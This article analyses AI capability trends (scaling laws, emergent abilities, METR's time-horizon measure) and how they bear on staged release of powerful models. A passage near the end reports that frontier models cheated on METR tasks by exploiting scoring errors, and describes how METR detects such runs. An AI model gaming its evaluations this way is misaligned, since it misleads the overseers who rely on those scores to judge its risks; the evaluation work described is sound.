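# Exponential AI progress, capability thresholds and staged release

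## The argument from a capability curve to a staged release

Staged release is the practice of giving people access to an AI model in steps instead of all at once. A developer may publish a small version before a large one, admit selected organisations before the public, or disable some functions for most users. Developers usually argue that capabilities rise along a steep exponential curve, and that at certain points on it a new model can do harm that earlier models could not, so it needs new restrictions.

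Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, reasoned this way in April 2026, when it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of technology companies and other organisations but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons: AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, others would soon have the same ability, and defenders needed a head start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, extends the argument to law, proposing that governments have the power to block a model that independent testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous.

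Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability grows along a steady, steep curve.
2. At some points on that curve the risks change in kind.
3. Developers can recognise those points in time to act.
4. Limiting access at such a point buys time, and people put that time to use.
5. So developers should stage the release of a model that reaches such a point.

Each premise needs different evidence. Showing that the curve is steady requires repeated measurements on a scale whose steps mean the same thing at the bottom and the top, and a reason to expect the process to continue. Amodei describes capability as exponential in computing power, but a release policy depends on growth per month or year, so it also needs an estimate of how fast computing power grows.

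Evidence that the risks change in kind has to come largely from outside the model, from what attackers could do before, what they can do with its help, and how well existing defences hold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends judging capabilities by whether they alter balances like this one between attackers and defenders, something a test score alone cannot show.

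Recognising a capability in time requires tests with a record of giving warning before release. That record is hard to maintain. Models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, who add that laboratory tests may not establish the broad abilities of greatest concern. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported a similar difficulty in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

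The claim about buying time depends on how long it takes before somebody else offers the same capability, and on how much more defenders accomplished in the interval than they would have anyway. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days. The credits are an input, so they don't show that the time was useful. Only a count of repaired flaws, compared with a plausible baseline, would show that.

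Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion depends on how one weighs the downsides of restriction, which also shuts out defenders and researchers who are not on the list. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Someone who shared his view of the danger could still weigh those downsides differently.

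### Three kinds of growth

A quantity C grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size:

dC/dt = rC, which gives C(t) = C₀eʳᵗ.

Here C₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r, however large C becomes. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

One example is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. These are growth rates of 1.29 and 1.93 per year, or 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold increases each year. The 95% confidence interval on the faster doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold in one year and 23-fold to 112-fold in two.

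Logistic growth adds a ceiling, L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y.

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As y rises, the bracket shrinks. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half the ceiling L, and then slows until the curve is nearly flat.

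How soon could an observer notice the difference? The solution is y(t) = L/(1 + αe⁻ᵏᵗ), where α is a constant fixed by the starting value. The matching exponential, the one that the logistic curve follows at the outset, is E(t) = (L/α)eᵏᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1 − y/L.

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling is therefore below the matching exponential by that same fraction. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, which is a lag of about 20 days if the doubling time is 131 days. It reaches its inflection point only 3.2 doubling times later, or roughly 14 months, where it is at half the exponential's value and one doubling time behind.

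Measurement error can easily hide a gap of 10%. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1-mini, is also about 5 points wide. By this rough conversion, the uncertainty about one model is as large as the whole gap at the inflection point. Averaging over many models reduces the uncertainty, but a ceiling is still hard to detect from the early part of the curve.

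Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-shaped curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling and then slow. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements cannot distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early data can help estimate the growth rate, but they provide almost no information about what will eventually limit it.

This is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a plateau as much as confident extrapolation. Sandberg and colleagues found that logistic fits to incomplete data tend to place the inflection point close to the present. They cite decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, made while production kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias, with fitting programs flattening the curve as early and as low as their constraints permit. So when *Are AI Capabilities Increasing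 Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds an inflection on 6 June 2025, the fit shows that a plateau is compatible with the data, but it doesn't show that one has begun.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses the equation dC/dt = rCᵖ for epidemics, with p between 0 and 1, so growth is at most exponential. If p is above 1, the proportional growth rate rises with C. With p = 2, the solution is C(t) = C₀/(1 − rC₀t), a hyperbola on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. C reaches infinity at a finite date, so the equation must stop describing any real quantity before then.

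The proposed mechanism in AI is that models help build better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of this trend, a system that develops its own successor unaided. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that three of four capability measures sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But a single change from one exponential to a steeper one would also count as acceleration, and a steeper exponential has no runaway date.

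The release argument depends less on the shape of the curve than the disputes over fits might suggest. If a dangerous level of ability lies at 90% of a logistic ceiling, the logistic curve still reaches it, about 3.3 doubling times later than the exponential would, or some 14 months at METR's faster pace. Levelling off removes the danger only if the ceiling lies below the dangerous level. Once a model has reached that level, the shape of the curve mainly affects how soon other developers will follow.

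### "Exponential" in which unit?

The same progress can look bounded, straight or exponential depending on what the vertical axis measures. The table below shows an imaginary series of models, each better than the last by the same amount. It assumes that 5 index points correspond to one doubling of task length, and that each step multiplies the odds of solving a benchmark question by e (about 2.7).

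| Index score | Task length | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 15 minutes | 12% |
| 135 | 30 minutes | 27% |
| 140 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 145 | 2 hours | 73% |
| 150 | 4 hours | 88% |
| 155 | 8 hours | 95% |
| 160 | 16 hours | 98% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while someone who saw only the task lengths would report explosive growth. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark distinguishes models only while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it, and so it hides long-run trends.

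The real measures behave similarly. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings of task length a year, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure. The close match is partly luck, since the conversion is approximate and the periods differ. Still, it shows that the same advance can fairly be described as both "linear" and "exponential". The index has no meaningful zero, so saying that a model's ECI has doubled is meaningless.

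Equal multiples of task length are not equal gains in ability, even though task length has a true zero and hours are easy to understand. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time humans take to complete it. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. A model therefore moves from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the horizons.

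*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" because the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time doubles every seven months. It extrapolates that models will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. But these multiples describe task length, and the data don't show what it would mean for ability itself to be 5,000 times greater. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that percentages, the ECI, prediction accuracy and time horizons all lack natural units of capability.

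That objection seems right, but it weakens the rhetoric around the release argument more than the argument itself. A release decision can use a unit tied to the harm in question, such as the cost of finding an exploitable flaw, without measuring "capability in general".

### Three meanings of "threshold"

In these debates, a threshold may be just a chosen level on some measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Amodei's proposal to require tests above a certain amount of training computation also relies on a chosen level. Such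 thresholds are comparatively easy to administer, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the same amount of computation can produce different levels of capability, and that developers can game a limit on computation.

"Threshold" can also mean the level at which some harm becomes feasible. Companies use it this way in their safety frameworks when they tie extra safeguards to specific dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking. The argument for staged release depends on this meaning, but this kind of threshold is much harder to locate because feasibility depends on defences and the attacker's skill as well as the model.

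Finally, people speak of a threshold when a model jumps above the earlier trend. McGuinness's *A Preview of Claude Mythos* quotes Amodei calling Mythos Preview "a particularly big jump". The size of a jump depends heavily on where the analyst ends the old trend. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it comes at the next model, Opus 4.6.

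A model can become capable of causing harm through steady progress alone, and can still be harmless after a large jump in capability. Appealing to both a steady curve and a leap above it in the same argument also creates some tension. The leap may well justify caution, but it also means that the curve was a poor predictor.

### Ways of staging a release

Staging by model size means publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. This helps only if the smaller versions are significantly less dangerous. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

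Staging by user group gives the full model to a limited set of users. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Staging by function varies what the same system will do for different users, usually with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three access tiers for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify.

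A developer can also stage a release by delaying general access until a set date or until a condition is met. For Mythos-level models, the condition was better protection against misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that, to the company's knowledge, no AI developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. These forms of staging overlap in practice, and the Mythos release was staged by user group, function and delay, but not by model size.

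Staged release restricts only outside access to a model. A capability exists first within the company that built the model, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and restricting customers does not change what the model does there. Limits meant to address dangers from internal use, above all from AI systems that carry out AI research, have to apply to training or to the developer's own use.

The steepness of the curve also affects how much time a restriction can give defenders. A rival whose best model handles tasks a quarter as long as the leader's is two doublings behind. If both follow the same trend, the rival needs 392 days to reach the leader's current level when the doubling time is 196 days, and 262 days when it is 131. Faster progress therefore shortens the head start that a given lead in capability provides, but also makes that head start more valuable to defenders.

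## Scaling laws and abilities that appear suddenly

The steadiest trend in language models concerns how well they predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its pretraining loss on a held-out text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, eᴸ. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of 10, which means that the model is on average about as unsure as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. Both numbers depend on the test text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so figures from different companies, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic published in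 2026, are comparable only if the companies agree on both or correct for the difference.

### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the authors. When training computation (or "compute") was the limiting factor, the loss followed a power law:

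L(C) = (k/C)^0.05,

where C is compute and k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67, and its perplexity would fall from 20 to 14.5. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

If compute grows exponentially, say tenfold a year, the loss falls by a constant 11% a year, for example from 3.00 to 2.67. How much this matters depends on what a model can do at 2.67 that it could not do at 3.00, which the formula does not predict.

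Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening, but noted that it had to come before the loss reached zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into their formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E stands for the unpredictability of language, which no amount of training removes, so only the other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

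The two groups also disagreed about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues, after training more than 400 models, recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which clearly outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. The trend Kaplan and colleagues found held over many orders of magnitude, but it led them to a poor recommendation for building the next model. This was partly because they had used the same training schedule for every run, which made models trained on less data perform worse than they could have.

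Researchers can now forecast loss quite accurately over moderate increases in compute. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 221 Chinchilla-style runs with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the loss of larger runs, with average errors of 1.3% for a power law and 0.8% for a more flexible curve. With Kaplan's exponent, though, a 1.3% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 30%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the small runs and the target grows.

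The small runs also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 to estimate the law accurately.

### Sudden abilities

Loss fell smoothly as models grew, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jumped suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing,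 while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

The same paper gives an example of how a lack of improvement with scale can mislead experts. GPT-3 failed at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its full 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

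Wei and colleagues did not treat the model size at which an ability appears as fixed, since better data can lower it. On MMLU, for example, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters later beat the largest GPT-3 with less compute.

This pattern would be bad for safety. If developers can't predict from harmless models what a slightly larger one will do, they may cross a capability threshold and only find out afterwards.

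### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that an n-token answer is entirely right is pⁿ. Scoring by the number of wrong tokens instead gives an average of n(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

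| Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens per ten | Ten-token answer fully right | Hundred-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

The second column shows that the model makes fewer mistakes at each step, but its improvement looks sudden in the last column, where it fails repeatedly and then succeeds.

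Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with scale when the answers were four or five digits long, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. The earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

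They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match with the target text and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. They could also create jumps in image-processing networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

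Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling as models grew, even among models that scored near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where small errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

### When only the whole answer counts

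A jump can matter even where the reply is right about its cause. The appropriate score depends on how the answer will be used. A translation with one wrong word in ten is often still useful, but a program that exploits a security flaw may do nothing if one token is wrong, and then the all-or-nothing score is the one that measures the danger. In the table, raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a hundred-token exploit from almost never working to working more than a third of the time, so the risk jumps even though the underlying skill grows smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the mathematical form of the score.

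A model that succeeds on 11% of attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked therefore has a usable tool well before the single-attempt score looks alarming. Being able to repair nearly correct answers helps the attacker in a similar way. Testers should copy the attacker's conditions, including the number of tries, or they will put the capability threshold in the wrong place.

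Another objection is that some jumps remain under gradual scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Scores on eight sets improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and the school maths problems of GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam set.

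The evidence from MMLU is less clear, because part of the jump may reflect models learning how to take a multiple-choice test, as well as anything they learned about law or chemistry. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and found that results on the benchmark improve smoothly with scale when the prompt is suitable. With the usual prompt, where the model answers with a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the answers. It explained 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the option, with almost no loss of accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, likewise note that models cannot handle the letter format until they have several billion parameters.

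*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers stronger evidence that some jumps are real. It compares training runs that differ only in their random starting point. On an addition task with longer numbers, the results fell into distinct clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure of error. If dangerous abilities behave like this, two runs with the same budget could end up on different sides of a threshold by chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviewed the dispute in November 2026 and concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems fair, although nobody has shown which jumps are real among the abilities that matter most for safety.

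### Predicting task scores before training

Since 2024, several groups have tried to forecast task scores directly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The study followed individual questions through each step of the scoring for five model families. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share dropped to 40% once the calculation compared the correct answer with the wrong options, and fell further when the result was converted to right or wrong. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how much probability models will give to the wrong answers. Gradual scoring did not solve this problem,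 which qualifies the hopeful message of the 2023 paper. All three researchers who wrote that paper also worked on this one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or jumped. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

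More careful designs do better on selected tasks. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, using about 1% of the compute that went into two target models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first predicted each target's loss on the correct answers, then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For the larger target, they forecast 51.3% on MMLU, and the model scored 51.6%. On ARC-Challenge they forecast 52.7%, and it scored 63.8%. Errors averaged about 4 points over eight tasks, but they had dropped two other tasks on which the small models did not improve steadily, so the average understates the method's error. For safety, an underestimate like the one on ARC-Challenge is worse than an overestimate, because the developer gets a more capable model than it prepared for.

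Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate step. In 130 training runs at Apple, accuracy Q, adjusted for guessing, was close to a simple law:

−ln Q = A/C^α,

with A and α fitted separately for each benchmark. They predicted results for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for the fit, with an average error of 2 points and an error of 5.6 points on GSM8K. They also describe a longer extrapolation by OpenAI, which forecast GPT-4's results on coding problems from models with a thousand times less compute.

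But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance because the results were too noisy, and those runs matter most to someone watching for a dangerous ability.

An example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) shows what is lost. On one benchmark, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Fitting the law above to the first two scores, with parameters in place of compute, gives a prediction of 72% for the largest model, which is fairly close to its actual score even though the jump looks sudden. This is weak evidence, because it rests on three points and a formula chosen in hindsight. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the smallest model's true score was 0.5%, the law predicts a score of 50% at about 50 billion parameters, and if it was 1.5%, at about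 93 billion. Both true scores are roughly 1%, and a test with a few hundred questions could hardly distinguish them.

### How much warning a developer gets

A developer planning a training run can thus predict its loss fairly well. It can also often predict scores on tasks that its existing models partly manage, usually to within a few points but sometimes missing by ten. If every existing model fails at a dangerous task, the developer has little to extrapolate from, and the loss forecast does not show whether the new model will succeed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues describe evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can tell in advance what those abilities will be.

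Different risks also scale differently. Held and colleagues found that some worrying tendencies, such as seeking influence, became more likely as pretraining compute grew, while adversarial ones did not. Their models used at most 10²⁰ operations, about three thousand times fewer than GPT-3, so the direction of these trends may not hold for current systems.

Later training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and ability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pretraining loss largely determines how well a model performs at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful answers, but that how fast the model then improves is much harder to explain.

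Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, show the combined effect across about 7,000 model versions. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceed, then checked whether the next generation stayed within the same boundary. It did on four of six benchmarks, but on difficult maths the boundary kept rising. In a field where the boundary rises like this, a legal threshold fixed in training compute would cover less and less of what it was meant to cover. Zhang and colleagues compared generations only within the same range of compute, so even the results on the four stable benchmarks are weak evidence about much larger models.

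Testers can recover some of the missing warning by running enough trials to measure a success rate of 0.5%, giving credit for completed steps of an attack, and testing versions of a model saved during training instead of waiting for the end. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a more direct method. Giving a model some extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more of this training data it appears in still weaker ones. A developer could use this to estimate when a model will acquire the ability without the extra training.

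The same result also raises a concern about open-weight models, since anyone who can download a model can give it that extra training. The model's effective threshold may therefore be lower than the one the developer measured.

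## METR's time-horizon curve

METR's time horizon puts weak and strong models on a single scale, based on how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter than the human time.

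### From task results to a trend line

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, writing a script that converts data files from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every task.

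METR then timed software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

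Next, 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted the tasks, with about eight runs per model and task. METR counted each run as a success or a failure, using a human-level score as the pass mark where a task gave partial credit. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

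The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date).

With dates in days, the doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The end points alone give a similar figure. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and its o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. This 3,300-fold increase is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or 193 days per doubling.

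The slope of the line is more certain than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI systems, every model's horizon will be overestimated by a similar factor, which moves the line up without making it steeper.

### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026 METR changed the suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and amended 53, which brought the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others were easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

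METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. With later models added, the old suite had given a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. The new suite gave the same figure, partly because the earliest models kept their old estimates. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At 89 days per doubling, task length would grow 17-fold in a year.

Although the models had not changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early values and higher later ones make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the interval describes the variation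 expected with an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs.

METR made a second correction within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best-performing model on 21 February, with a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on METR. On 3 March METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5.

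The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider than either correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and the guesswork in estimating how long they take humans. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," said David Rein, also of METR, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

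### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose that a developer or a government wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a working month. If D is the doubling time, the wait from a horizon h is

D × log₂(160/h).

The threshold is 3.74 doublings from 12 hours. The count in the table starts in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date reached |
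|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Trend since 2024 | 330 days | January 2027 |
| 107 days | Fast end of the interval since 2023 | 400 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days | Trend since 2023 | 490 days | June 2027 |
| 161 days | Slow end of the interval since 2023 | 600 days | September 2027 |
| 196 days | Trend since 2019 | 730 days | February 2028 |

Every day added to the doubling time delays the threshold by almost four days. The two trends that METR reports most prominently, one since 2019 and one since 2023, give dates eight months apart. Kwa and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they extrapolated to a month of work. The long trend gave 2029, and the most recent models gave 2027.

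The starting point matters even more. With a doubling time of 131 days, the wait is about 640 days if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, but only 170 days if it had 66. The correction from 14.5 to 12 hours delayed the threshold by just 36 days. Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model reduces the uncertainty about the starting point, because the line averages over many models, but it misses any real jump.

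### Models beyond the top of the scale

Like any benchmark, METR's suite can measure a model accurately only while the model still fails many of the tasks. The longest tasks in the 2026 suite take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. Tasks added in January lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its interval was wide again.

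When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, later listed three recent models without a score: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR gives general reasons: it has limited capacity, prioritises tests that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. It also warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. According to Metavert, clean comparisons became harder later in 2026 because the strongest models exceeded the benchmark's range or cheated on it.

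Cheating here means passing a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. This removes false successes, but counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. The more often a model cheats, the more its time horizon depends on whether those runs count as successes or failures.

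Both problems are worst for the most capable models, so a trend line fitted only to models with clean scores may leave out the results that matter most for a release decision.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is two doublings beyond a working week, so at this pace models would complete month-long tasks about seven months after Astra. At the 2019–2025 pace, it would take about 13 months.

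The new suite extends the range to longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, which weakens the link to measured human work that made the scale attractive. Timing several specialists on a task of 100 hours or more is expensive, and many of them would fail or give up.

### How good are the human times?

Estimated times were already common before November. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths across the whole suite are expert estimates, used because timings were missing or unusable.

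ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages include only the people who succeeded.

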